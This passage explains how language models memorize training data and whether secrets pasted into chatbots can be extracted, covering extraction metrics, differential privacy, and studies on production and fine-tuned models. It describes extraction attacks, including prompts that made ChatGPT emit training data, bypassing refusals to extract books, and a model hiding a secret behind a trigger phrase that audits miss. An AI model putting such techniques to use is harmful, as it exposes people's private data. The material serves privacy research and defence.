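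Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, made a similar accusation that month, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, agreed with him. Nadella and Karp both have a commercial interest in the argument. Microsoft sells the kind of private cloud environment that Nadella recommends, and Palantir sells a platform that it says lets companies use any model without exposing their know-how. Nadella is less concerned about consumers. *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out of* (Landymore, 2026) reports his view that it is reasonable for people to give their data in exchange for a free service.

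Anthropic says that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will, and that the 30-day rule was not meant to let it do so. OpenAI says that it doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Forlini reports that many security experts still suspect the companies of learning from customers in subtler ways, but neither Forlini nor Nolan identifies a case in which a provider used a business customer's know-how in a model or a competing product.

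There is better evidence that such learning is possible. Cursor trains its Composer model by turning users' reactions into scores every few hours, which is close to the process Nadella describes. But Cursor has described this practice publicly, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic secretly do the same with business customers who have refused to allow it.

Providers can also learn about customers without training a model. OpenAI's guide distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes analytics and usage statistics. A provider could use system data to see which industries rely on its coding tools and decide which products to build next, but not to learn how the engineer's company sets its prices. An employee could reveal that more directly by correcting an assistant in a personal account, because the corrections may become training data under the consumer terms.

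There is no documented case of a provider breaking its promise not to train on customer data, but this is only limited reassurance because customers can't inspect the training sets. A company would have trouble detecting a breach unless a model produced something that only the company could have supplied. A company that doesn't trust the promise can run an open-weight model on its own machines.

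## What it means for a model to have memorized a record

Suppose a provider trains a model on the chat in which the engineer pasted the billing file. The file affects the weights, but the model may be unable to repeat the database password. It may have learned only that configuration files need commas. To find out whether a model has memorized its data, a company needs a test that distinguishes memorized text from general skill.

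### Memorization, extraction and membership

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction. A model has memorized training data if the data is stored in its weights. Extraction happens when the model reproduces memorized text in its output. Only memorized text can be extracted, but a model may have memorized text that no known prompt brings out.

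Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) draw finer distinctions between extraction, regurgitation and reconstruction. Extraction means that a user deliberately gets the model to produce a near-exact copy of a record. Regurgitation means that the model produces such a copy, whatever the user intended, as it would if a stranger asked for a sample configuration file and received the customer's. Reconstruction means getting the copy out of the model by any means, including methods that bypass its normal operation.

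A model can learn from records without memorizing them, which is called generalization. For example, a model trained on thousands of configuration files can write a plausible new one, with a password line in the usual place, without storing any of the originals. The new file may match a real one for a line or two by coincidence, since many files share the same lines.

Membership inference is a test of whether a given record was in the training data. A tester might find that the model assigns a higher probability to the engineer's file than to similar files from outside the training set. The tester already has the file, so they learn nothing new about its contents.

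A strong sign that a record was in the training data does not mean that someone could extract it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the data they used to fine-tune four small models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one membership test scored above 0.96 at distinguishing planted secrets from unseen ones in several models. In a related set of training runs, the same test scored only 0.54 at predicting which secrets a model would output.

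### How long a match must be

Researchers usually demonstrate memorization through extraction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who argues that when someone extracts a large and unique enough passage, "the only possible explanation" is that the model stored it. According to Cooper, the field usually requires a passage of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Each added word multiplies the possible continuations, so a longer passage is much less likely to match by chance.

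Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how apparent memorization varies with the length of the reproduced text in OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training set. They chose 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that set and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued word for word. It reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, in a passage that turned out to contain text from the training data.

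Matched comparisons like this also expose prompts that supply the answer themselves. A chatbot told to repeat a long passage in the prompt will do so whether or not the passage was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues found a less obvious case in an earlier method, which searches for a short prompt that produces a chosen sentence. The method made Llama 2 13B output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which looked like memorization. But it also made the model output a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place long after the model was trained.

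### A disputed claim about memorized books

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. They fine-tuned the models to expand plot summaries into full prose and then tested them on books outside the fine-tuning data. Any memorized text would therefore have come from the models' original training. They calculated the coverage of each book in four steps:

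1. They split the book into excerpts of 300–500 words, and GPT-4o summarized each one at about half its length, keeping the order of the sentences.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote 100 versions of each excerpt from its summary.
3. Software marked every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book, after discarding five-word runs that also appeared in the summary.
4. The coverage was the share of the book's words that the software had marked at least once.

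Cooper objects that five words is far too short. A model can write "two cups on the table" without having memorized a novel that contains the phrase, and 100 attempts at every excerpt give such phrases many chances to match. For 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no attempt matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

The summaries also give away some of the book's wording. Cooper imagines a summary that mentions Frodo, Sam and a late-night decision to go down to the marsh. Given that summary, a capable model might write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the book contains those eight words, the software counts them as memorized, because no five of them appear in a row in the summary.

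Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply, but the current version of their paper addresses several of Cooper's objections to an earlier version. It reports the lengths of the matches, and most are short, which supports Cooper's first objection. Runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the covered text when the researchers fine-tuned on a different author and 90% when they fine-tuned on the same author.

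The current version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Coverage averaged 11% when the researchers compared books with text the models had written from summaries of unrelated books. In the main experiments, it averaged 35% for the same author and 49% for different authors, so random overlap explains only part of the result. But this test can't detect leakage, because the summaries described other books.

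On leakage, the researchers found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest match. But Cooper was concerned about the short matches, and had proposed running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would test for chance and leakage together.

Cooper accepts the long runs, the longest of which exceeded 460 words, as genuine extraction. The models had clearly memorized parts of some books, but the coverage figures don't reliably measure how much.

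### Four measures

**Discoverable extraction** is the standard test. The tester gives the model the opening of a training record and has it choose the most probable token at every step. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) counts the rest of the record as extractable if each token xᵢ satisfies:

xᵢ = the token v with the highest P(v | opening, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

For the billing file, the tester might give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether its next 50 match the file. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls the result a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, since the tester already has the file's actual opening. Attacks by people without the training data give a loose lower bound.

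**Probabilistic extraction** allows for the fact that chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random, so a model may output a secret on some attempts and not on others. The probability p of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of outputting a database password on each sampled attempt, a test that always takes the most probable token may miss it, but 300 sampled attempts have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

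By this measure, a model can memorize much more of a text than anyone could practically extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer novel by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. The model gave passages covering 68.5% of the older book higher probabilities than anything in the newer one, which is evidence that it had memorized them. Yet only 12.3% of the older book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, which is high enough to count as memorized in this comparison, would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

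**Counterfactual memorization** compares models trained with a record x and models trained without it:

mem(x) = average score on x when x is in the training data − average score on x when it is not

Suppose models trained on the billing file give its price line an average probability of 0.70, while otherwise similar models give it 0.10. The counterfactual memorization is the difference, 0.60. Models could predict a standard copyright notice without this file, so both groups might give it 0.95, and the difference would be zero. Subtracting removes the effect of generalization, but it requires training many models.

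Testers commonly score memorization by looking only at the probabilities a model assigns along the record's own text. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that a high score of this kind does not guarantee that anyone can extract the record, and that a low score does not rule it out. They also built a model that output a secret word for word when given one reserved trigger phrase, though standard audits found nothing wrong. Hiding a secret this way requires control of the training run, so the finding matters most to a company that relies on someone else's audit of a model it did not train.

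**Exposure**, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019, is designed for short secrets. A tester plants a random secret, called a canary, in the training data. After training, the tester ranks it against every other candidate of the same form by the probability the model gives each one:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

If the secret ranks first among 1,024 candidates, its exposure is 10 − 0 = 10 bits. If it ranks 512th, its exposure is 10 − 9 = 1 bit. A secret that was not in the training data would have about an even chance of scoring 1 bit or less.

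### Why passwords and phone numbers need a different test

A password or phone number is usually much shorter than 50 tokens, so the minimum used for prose would exclude the data that companies most want to protect. Length matters in prose only because a long match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and a match to a short random secret can be just as unlikely. There are about 5 × 10²³ possible 12-character passwords using the letters, digits and symbols on a keyboard, so if a model outputs the right one unprompted, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Outputting "Password123" would not show memorization, because a model could produce it without ever seeing the engineer's file.

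Many real secrets fall between these extremes. Someone who knows an employee's name and company can often guess the email address, and someone who knows the first six digits of a ten-digit phone number has only 10,000 possibilities left. A fair test therefore needs similar secrets the model has not seen. Noor and colleagues gave each model the text that came before an address or number and counted a success only if the exact value appeared in the output. They also kept 1,000 similar addresses and numbers out of training for comparison. Exposure scored 0.69 at predicting which secrets the models would output, well short of a perfect 1, so it can't replace an extraction attempt.

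### Repetition, model size and prompt length

Noor and colleagues cite earlier research showing that memorization increases with the number of copies in the training data, the size of the model and the length of the prompt.

A model is more likely to memorize a repeated record because each copy adjusts the weights in roughly the same direction. After one pass over the billing file, later examples may largely cancel the adjustment. If the password also appears in a support ticket, three emails and a deployment script, training reinforces the adjustment each time. When Noor and colleagues planted the same 50 secrets at different frequencies, one model output none of those that appeared once and 90% of those that appeared ten times.

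A model with more weights has more capacity to store details of individual records in addition to general patterns. A test on a small model may therefore underestimate how much a larger one would memorize from the same data.

Fewer continuations fit a longer prompt. Thousands of files might contain "db_password =", but only one contains those words after a particular customer's name and price list. Someone who already has most of a document can therefore extract the rest more easily, and a former employee may know more of it than a stranger.

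### Memorizing a preference

Providers also train on users' judgments of answers, and a model can memorize these judgments without being able to recite any text. The training often uses a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for how much people would like it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied counterfactual memorization to such models. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of users' choices between two answers. Each choice was in the training data of 20 models and absent from the other five. Its memorization score was:

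P(model ranks the pair as the user did | pair in training) − P(model ranks the pair as the user did | pair not in training)

If the probability of agreement with the engineer's choice is 0.9 for models trained on it and 0.6 for the others, the score is 0.3. The models trained on the choice have memorized that this engineer preferred one repair to another. A 50-token match can't detect this, because a reward model outputs a number rather than text.

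The reward models tended to memorize easy cases, in which the user strongly preferred one answer. They also learned shortcuts unrelated to the quality of the answer, such as the style of chatbots that people usually liked. In one dataset, they memorized a trait linked to users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. A reward model can therefore learn something about the people who gave feedback even if it can't repeat what they wrote.

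### Differential privacy

The measures so far test a model after training. Differential privacy (DP) instead sets a mathematical limit in advance on how much any one record can change the result. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D might contain the engineer's file and D′ omit it. S might be the set of models that output the database password. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually meet the condition by capping how much each example can change the weights and then adding random noise.

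With ε = 5, e^ε is about 148. Suppose a model trained without the file would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of outputting the password. Training on the file can raise that chance to at most 148 in 100,000, or about 0.15%, plus δ. But if the starting chance were 1%, multiplying it by 148 would give more than 100%, so the limit would offer almost no protection.

The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how hard the secret is to guess. According to a formula from Che and colleagues, if ε = 5 and δ = 0, an attacker with one guess has at most a 1% chance of guessing the secret if it is at least as hard to guess as a random choice among about 15,000 options. A random ten-digit number easily meets that condition, but a four-digit PIN, which has only 10,000 possibilities, does not. The same guarantee barely limits counterfactual memorization, capping it at 0.987 when the maximum is 1.

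Repetition weakens the guarantee because it applies to each record separately. If the password appears in two records, removing both can change the result by a factor of up to e⁵ × e⁵, or about 22,000. With ten records the factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to be a useful limit. Che and colleagues show that this multiplication slightly overstates the worst case for counterfactual memorization, but the protection still weakens with every copy. Noor and colleagues extracted no secrets at ε = 5, even those that appeared 50 times. This is better than the guarantee requires, but it applies only to the attacks they tried.

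A developer can also apply the guarantee to all of one customer's data instead of to each document. The copies in that customer's files then count as a single record, though training usually needs more noise.

### When a chatbot's output resembles an internal document

A few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, an Amazon lawyer warned colleagues not to give it confidential information, including code. Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the lawyer as saying that inputs might help train "a further iteration" of ChatGPT, and that there had already been instances in which "its output closely matches existing material". The article does not include any of those outputs.

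Before a company concludes that a model memorized what its employees submitted, it should rule out several other explanations:

- The text was already in the context window, because someone had pasted it earlier in the chat or the assistant had retrieved it from a connected folder, its saved memory or the web.
- The prompt supplied the distinctive parts. An employee who describes a project, its function names and its discount rules may get back something very similar to the internal document.
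- The material was public. The model may have memorized it from a website, a code library or an earlier leak instead of from an employee's chat.
- The model solved the same problem in the same way. Two competent programmers often write nearly identical code for a routine task.
- The company's document came from an AI system in the first place, so a similar model produced similar wording.
- The employees submitted the data after the developer had fixed the model's weights.

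Memorization of employees' chats is an unlikely explanation in Amazon's case, because ChatGPT had been public for only a few weeks and the lawyer described training on inputs as something that might happen in a later version. Another employee reported that ChatGPT had correctly answered several of Amazon's coding interview questions. It could have done so through ordinary programming ability, or because its training data included questions that former candidates had posted online.

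A company that suspects a chatbot has memorized documents its employees submitted should save the exact prompt and output, then repeat the request in a new session with memory, search and connected apps turned off. A match of 50 tokens or more, or a random identifier that appears nowhere else, would be much stronger evidence than a similar structure or tone. The company can also run the same test on comparable documents that no employee has given to an AI service. If the chatbot matches those equally well, the resemblance is not evidence that it memorized the submitted ones.

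## Whether submitted data can be recovered from a trained model

A common warning about chatbots is that if someone pastes in a secret, a stranger can get it out later. In the engineer's case, the stranger might be a competitor who opens the same service a year later and asks what the customer pays. For the competitor to succeed, five things must all be true:

1. The provider keeps the text.
2. The provider selects it for training, and the secret survives any filtering.
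3. The model memorizes the secret.
4. Someone who doesn't have the secret can get the model to output it.
5. That person can tell that the output is genuine.

The chance that all five steps happen is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. If each were 50%, the competitor would succeed about 3% of the time. Nobody has published all five figures for a real service. Outsiders can experiment on memorization and extraction, but only the provider knows which chats it selected.

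The odds also depend on what the attacker wants. In targeted extraction, the attacker seeks a particular secret, such as one customer's prices. In untargeted extraction, the attacker collects whatever training data the model outputs. If each document had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking, the engineer's company would face little risk, but a provider that had trained on a billion documents would still expect about a thousand of them to leak.

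### From the chat to the training set

Zero data retention or a self-hosted model prevents the provider from storing submitted data, so the provider can't train on it. A promise not to train also keeps the data out of the model, as long as the provider honors it. On consumer accounts that allow training, the odds that a given chat is used are unknown, because the companies don't publish what share of chats they select.

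Filters that remove phone numbers and email addresses would miss a confidential price list. Noor and colleagues note that developers may also remove duplicate documents to reduce leakage. This helps if someone has pasted the same file ten times, but it helps less if a password appears in ten differently worded support tickets.

### What researchers have extracted from production models

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) reported the first large-scale extraction of training data from ChatGPT, carried out that year. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025) added a second attack on ChatGPT and results for Google's Gemini. The researchers had no inside access to either model and didn't know what was in the training data.

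When researchers used ordinary prompts, ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing, because only 0.02% of the tokens it output belonged to passages they could match to likely training data. They then found a type of prompt that made the model stop behaving like a chatbot and output memorized text about 150 times as often. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT, some containing personal information. The same approach recovered only 23 examples from Gemini, for $113. OpenAI has since blocked this attack.

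The second attack used OpenAI's service for fine-tuning its models. After fine-tuning, more than 23% of attempts produced training data, and the researchers could reconstruct news articles of their choice. They thought this attack would be harder to block without major changes to the fine-tuning service.

These results show that a production model can reveal training text to someone who doesn't already have it, but they provide little evidence about customers' chats. To confirm that an output was training data, the researchers searched for it in nine terabytes of public web text. If ChatGPT had output a passage from a private chat, the search would have found no match and they wouldn't have counted it.

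Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen published books from four models on sale in August and September 2025. They supplied a sentence or so from the start of a book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. They counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

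| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests | Did they have to bypass a refusal to start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

The figures come from each model's most successful run, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and it may have memorized later chapters too. Most of the other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, including *1984*.

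As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the developers had finished collecting training data for all four models. The attempt failed at the first step every time, which makes it unlikely that the models produced the matching passages by skill or luck. When the researchers retested in December 2025, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

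### Why a bestseller is easier to extract than a pasted file

Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that earlier researchers had found to be heavily memorized by another model, Llama 3.1 70B. Copies of these books appear in several widely used training collections, and readers quote the famous ones widely online. The billing file, by contrast, might appear in the training data only once.

The attacker also has a much better starting point with a book, because anyone can look up the first line of *1984*, while a competitor probably doesn't know how the engineer's file begins. Once a model has reproduced one page of a novel, the attacker can use that page to prompt it for the next. A short configuration file doesn't contain enough text for this to help. An attacker with a copy of the novel can also see where the model's output departs from the original.

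Extraction failed even for some published books. The researchers couldn't get any of the four models to continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, although it was in the collection of pirated books from which they took their reference copies.

A model can sometimes reproduce a passage that appeared only once in its training data. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine tested 1,000 passages that each appeared exactly once in the Pile, a public training set. They gave models trained on the Pile the first 50 tokens of each passage, generated 20 continuations and picked the most likely one. It matched the next 50 tokens exactly for 19.8% of the passages with a model of 125 million parameters, and for 70.6% with a model of 6 billion. The passages had been chosen because they were fairly easy to extract,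 so the rates for ordinary documents would be far lower. Near-copies elsewhere in the Pile may also have raised the rates.

Neither these studies nor the experiments on smaller models described below include a confirmed case of one customer's chat coming out of a production model's weights. The Amazon lawyer's 2023 warning about ChatGPT isn't one, since memorization of employees' chats was an unlikely explanation for what the lawyer had seen. The lack of a confirmed case is only modest reassurance, because an outsider who sees an unfamiliar price list in a chatbot's answer has no way to look it up, and the company that owns the list may never see the answer.

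The closest evidence comes from open models whose developers published their training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes an attack on the examples that developers use after pretraining to teach a model to act as an assistant, and reports that many of the outputs were identical or very close to training examples. Text in the form of a conversation can therefore be memorized and extracted like any other text. The researchers needed the published data to confirm this, so they couldn't run the same check on a model trained on private chats. They also measured closeness with software that compares the overall similarity of texts, which wouldn't show whether a model had output the right password.

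### Secrets planted in fine-tuned models

The chance of recovering data is different when a company fine-tunes a model on its own records. The company has already kept and selected the data, the dataset is small, and training usually goes over each record several times. Researchers can also study this situation properly, because they can plant secrets in the training data and know exactly what the model should and shouldn't have learned.

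Noor and colleagues did this with their four models, which had about 1–2 billion parameters. The training data contained 75,000 ordinary examples of three tasks: classifying news stories, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and listing the personal information in a passage. They added the 800 email addresses and phone numbers to these examples in six groups: 200 appeared once, 150 twice, 150 five times, 120 ten times, 100 twenty times and 80 fifty times.

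They fine-tuned each model three times, with different random choices each time, and then tried to extract every secret. Their attacker knew the text just before each secret and could prompt the model, but couldn't see its weights or training data. The table shows the average share of secrets that each model produced after ordinary training.

| Copies in the training data | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | VaultGemma-1B |
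|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 46.9% | 16.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 88.1% | 64.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Repeating a secret made extraction more likely in every model, but the number of copies needed varied widely. With ten copies of each secret, an attacker would recover most of them from Gemma-2-2B and almost none from Gemma-3-1B. Google pretrained VaultGemma with differential privacy, but its privacy guarantee covers only the pretraining data. The model still output nearly half of the secrets that appeared fifty times in the fine-tuning data.

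Leakage also depends on the training settings, so the table doesn't give safe limits. In a separate set of runs, Noor and colleagues used the settings that gave each model the best accuracy. Gemma-3-1B then output an average of 29.8% of the secrets that appeared only once, although this varied a lot between runs, and 93.6% of those that appeared ten times. With the settings used for the table, the figures were 0% and 1.1%. The choice of settings mattered as much as the choice of model, and a company that tunes for accuracy may increase leakage without noticing.

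The researchers also fine-tuned all four models with differential privacy at ε = 5. They made 9,600 extraction attempts, covering 800 secrets in three versions of each model, and recovered nothing. Ten more attempts per secret, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, also recovered nothing. Tests at ε = 3 and ε = 8 gave the same result.

This protection made the models much worse at their tasks. On the test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, and VaultGemma's fell from 54.1% to 32.4%. The test has three possible answers, so VaultGemma did no better than guessing. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy dropped less, from 86.5% to 73.8%, or from 87.2% to 79.2% with settings chosen for its accuracy. A larger model might lose even less, but the experiment didn't include one.

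In the same study, capping each example's effect on the weights without adding the noise that differential privacy requires did not reliably reduce extraction. The cap cut Gemma-2-2B's extraction rate at ten copies from 88.1% to 40.8%, but Gemma-3-1B's rate at fifty copies rose from 61.7% to 83.3%.

Membership tests predicted extraction poorly overall, and their reliability varied between models. The main test scored 0.47 for Gemma-2-2B after ordinary training, slightly worse than chance, and 0.79 for VaultGemma with the cap. Therefore, a company can't rely on these tests to find its most exposed records.

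### Phone numbers in company email

Al Sahili and colleagues found much more leakage from secrets that appeared only once. They used a public research dataset of real emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They fine-tuned two small models on 14,500 general emails and 2,000 target emails containing phone numbers. Of the target emails, 1,000 appeared once, and four groups of 250 appeared two, three, four and five times respectively. The attacker gave the model the text before the phone number in each email and took the model's most likely continuation.

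Llama-3.2-1B output 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once and 73.6% of those that appeared five times. Qwen-2.5-1.5B output 44.8% and 94.4%, respectively. Noor and colleagues had used the same Llama model and recovered none of the secrets that appeared only once in their main experiment.

The most likely reason is that Al Sahili and colleagues trained their models more strongly. They set the learning rate, which controls how far the software adjusts the weights at each step, twenty times higher, and updated the weights after every 4 examples instead of every 64. Both teams went over their data three times, so even a secret with "one copy" was used three times. Another possible reason is that the Enron emails have been public for years, so the pretraining data may have included some of the numbers. The same numbers may also have appeared in other messages among the general emails.

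The experiment still matters for companies because they might fine-tune models on their email. A signature block also gives an attacker an easy prompt, because anyone who has received an email from an employee knows the lines just before the phone number.

### Booking details from a task bot

Some companies fine-tune a model for a specific task, such as booking a restaurant. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a bot of this kind, which they made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 8,438 conversations about restaurant, hotel, train and similar bookings. At each turn, the bot writes a short structured record of what the customer wants, such as the type of food, the time and the number of people.

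The researchers tried to extract these records rather than the customers' messages, which they considered impossible to extract directly. The bot was trained to predict the record and its own reply from the conversation, but not what the customer had typed. As with training on human feedback, an answer that quoted the engineer's password would be at more risk than the pasted file.

The researchers let their attacker see the probabilities that the bot assigned to possible outputs, which many commercial services hide. The attacker, who knew nothing about any booking, generated thousands of candidate records and ranked them by how likely they were to be real. In the best case, 42% of the top 100 matched training data. When the attacker started with part of a real record, more than 70% of the top 100 matched in the best case, and the researchers recovered thousands of records in total. They suggest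 that an attacker might get part of a record from a debugging log or an insider.

These percentages overstate the harm to individual customers. Zhang and colleagues counted even an incomplete record as recovered if its details appeared together in any training record. "A train on Friday for two people" would count, but it identifies nobody. Without a starting fragment, the correct records contained fewer than two details on average before ranking. The danger is greater when the attacker already knows whose trip it is and wants the rest of the itinerary.

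The attack at first became less accurate as the fragment given to the attacker grew longer, contrary to the usual pattern. Details from the start of a conversation stay in the record at every later turn, so the bot trains on them many times. If a customer asks for a cheap restaurant in the first of ten turns, that preference appears in all ten records, while a detail from the last turn appears only once. A longer fragment already contained more of the repeated details, so the attacker had to guess the rarer ones. Accuracy began to improve again only when the fragment had more than six details.

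### Secrets that become easier to extract after fine-tuning

A failed extraction attempt doesn't prove that a model no longer holds a secret. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models of about 0.1–4 billion parameters that had learned people's email addresses from the Enron data. After further training on unrelated Wikipedia text, the models output fewer of the addresses when given the owners' names. The paper then examined whether an attacker could reverse this decline without any real addresses to train on.

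The attacker briefly fine-tuned each model using only text that the model had generated. This raised the share of 100 target addresses the attacker could recover by 6 to 21 percentage points. The largest increase was in GPT-2 Medium, from 42% to 63%, while GPT-2 Large went from 55% to 72%. In these two models, recovery also increased when the fine-tuning involved none of the people whose addresses the attacker wanted.

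The fine-tuning might only have made the models better at guessing how Enron formed its addresses. To test this, Li and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to a version of GPT-2 Medium that they hadn't trained on the target addresses. It produced 13% of them both before and after, so the gain depended on the earlier training on those addresses.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers replaced the addresses with random pairings, so the attack might not recover a random password. The effect also nearly disappeared in models they had trained to forget the addresses. The attacker has to be able to fine-tune the model and see its probabilities, which is easy with downloaded weights but not with an ordinary chatbot account. Companies that release a fine-tuned model or let customers fine-tune it further should test for leaks after additional fine-tuning as well as before.

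### Telling a real secret from an invented one

Even if a model outputs the engineer's price list, the competitor has to realize that it is real, which is hard because language models also produce convincing inventions. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model wrote pages with the right characters and events, but no passage counted as extracted. A reader without the book could easily have taken those pages for the original. A competitor who asks for a customer's prices may likewise get a neat table of made-up prices.

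Recognizing training data was once the main obstacle for researchers too. Before 2023, attacks on the older model GPT-2 had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of its training data, while tests that prompted other models with their own training text suggested that models memorized around 1%. Nasr and colleagues ran the older style of attack on models with public training sets, so they could check every output automatically, and found that the attacks had worked much better than anyone had been able to verify. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. Apart from quotations, they had found no accidental match longer than 25 tokens in news articles written after the training sets were complete, and they doubled that length to be safe.

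An attacker who wants private data has no such collection to search, but the model's probabilities can help distinguish correct data from incorrect data. In the Enron experiment, the model assigned a higher probability to a correct phone number than to an incorrect one about 91% of the time. More elaborate membership tests did little better.

How useful such a test is depends on what share of the attacker's guesses are correct. In one experiment with the Pile passages, Al Sahili and colleagues set their best test to accept 5% of wrong guesses, and it accepted 41% of correct ones. About half of all the guesses were correct, so roughly nine in ten of the accepted guesses would be correct. If only one guess in a thousand were correct, the same test would accept about 120 wrong guesses for each correct one.

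An attacker can confirm some secrets without a statistical test, for example by trying a password or calling a phone number. A price list is harder to confirm, although a competitor who already knows one or two of the prices could check them against the list.

### A file pasted once and a password in twenty tickets

Suppose the engineer pastes the billing file once into a consumer chatbot whose provider trains on chats. The provider may never select that chat for training. If it does, the file is one document in a vast training set, and the model may learn nothing specific from it. To recover the prices, the competitor would also need a prompt close to the file's wording and some way to recognize the real prices. No experiment has measured how likely this whole sequence is, but most of the conditions that made extraction succeed elsewhere are missing here.

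Suppose the engineer's employer fine-tunes a small model on its support tickets, and twenty of them contain the same database password. The company kept the tickets and selected them for training itself, so neither step is in doubt. In the main experiment by Noor and colleagues, two of the four models output about 94% of the secrets that appeared twenty times, while the other two output 6–8%. Those secrets were email addresses and phone numbers, and a random password might be harder to memorize. But a support worker who has seen similar tickets may know the line that usually comes before the password, and could prompt the model with it and check the answer by trying to log in.

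Many cases fall between these two. Several employees may paste the same credential into their chats, or one employee may quote it throughout a long conversation. As the task-bot experiment showed, even something a person types once can end up in many training examples. A company estimating its risk should therefore count how often a secret appears in the training data, which may differ greatly from how often someone pasted it.

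## What recorded leaks from organizations show

Recorded incidents show how organizations have lost control of data in practice, while extraction experiments measure what an attacker could get out of a model under chosen conditions. In the best-documented incidents, data was exposed in one of five ways: an employee sent it to an outside service, a sharing link exposed it, a company's own AI assistant read messages it was supposed to skip, outsiders could reach the AI system's database, or a flaw let data out of a private chat. In several of these cases, nobody is known to have stolen anything. Leaks that AI agents cause by acting on their own are a separate problem, more like that of supervising insiders.

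### Employees send data to an outside service

In 2023 Samsung engineers uploaded source code and confidential documents to ChatGPT. *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools*, an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the harm as the data ending up on external servers beyond the company's control. It does not report that another ChatGPT user saw the code.

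In a similar US government case, officials told Politico that Madhu Gottumukkala had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. He was then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", according to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*. The uploads set off automated security warnings, and the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviewed whether they had done any damage.

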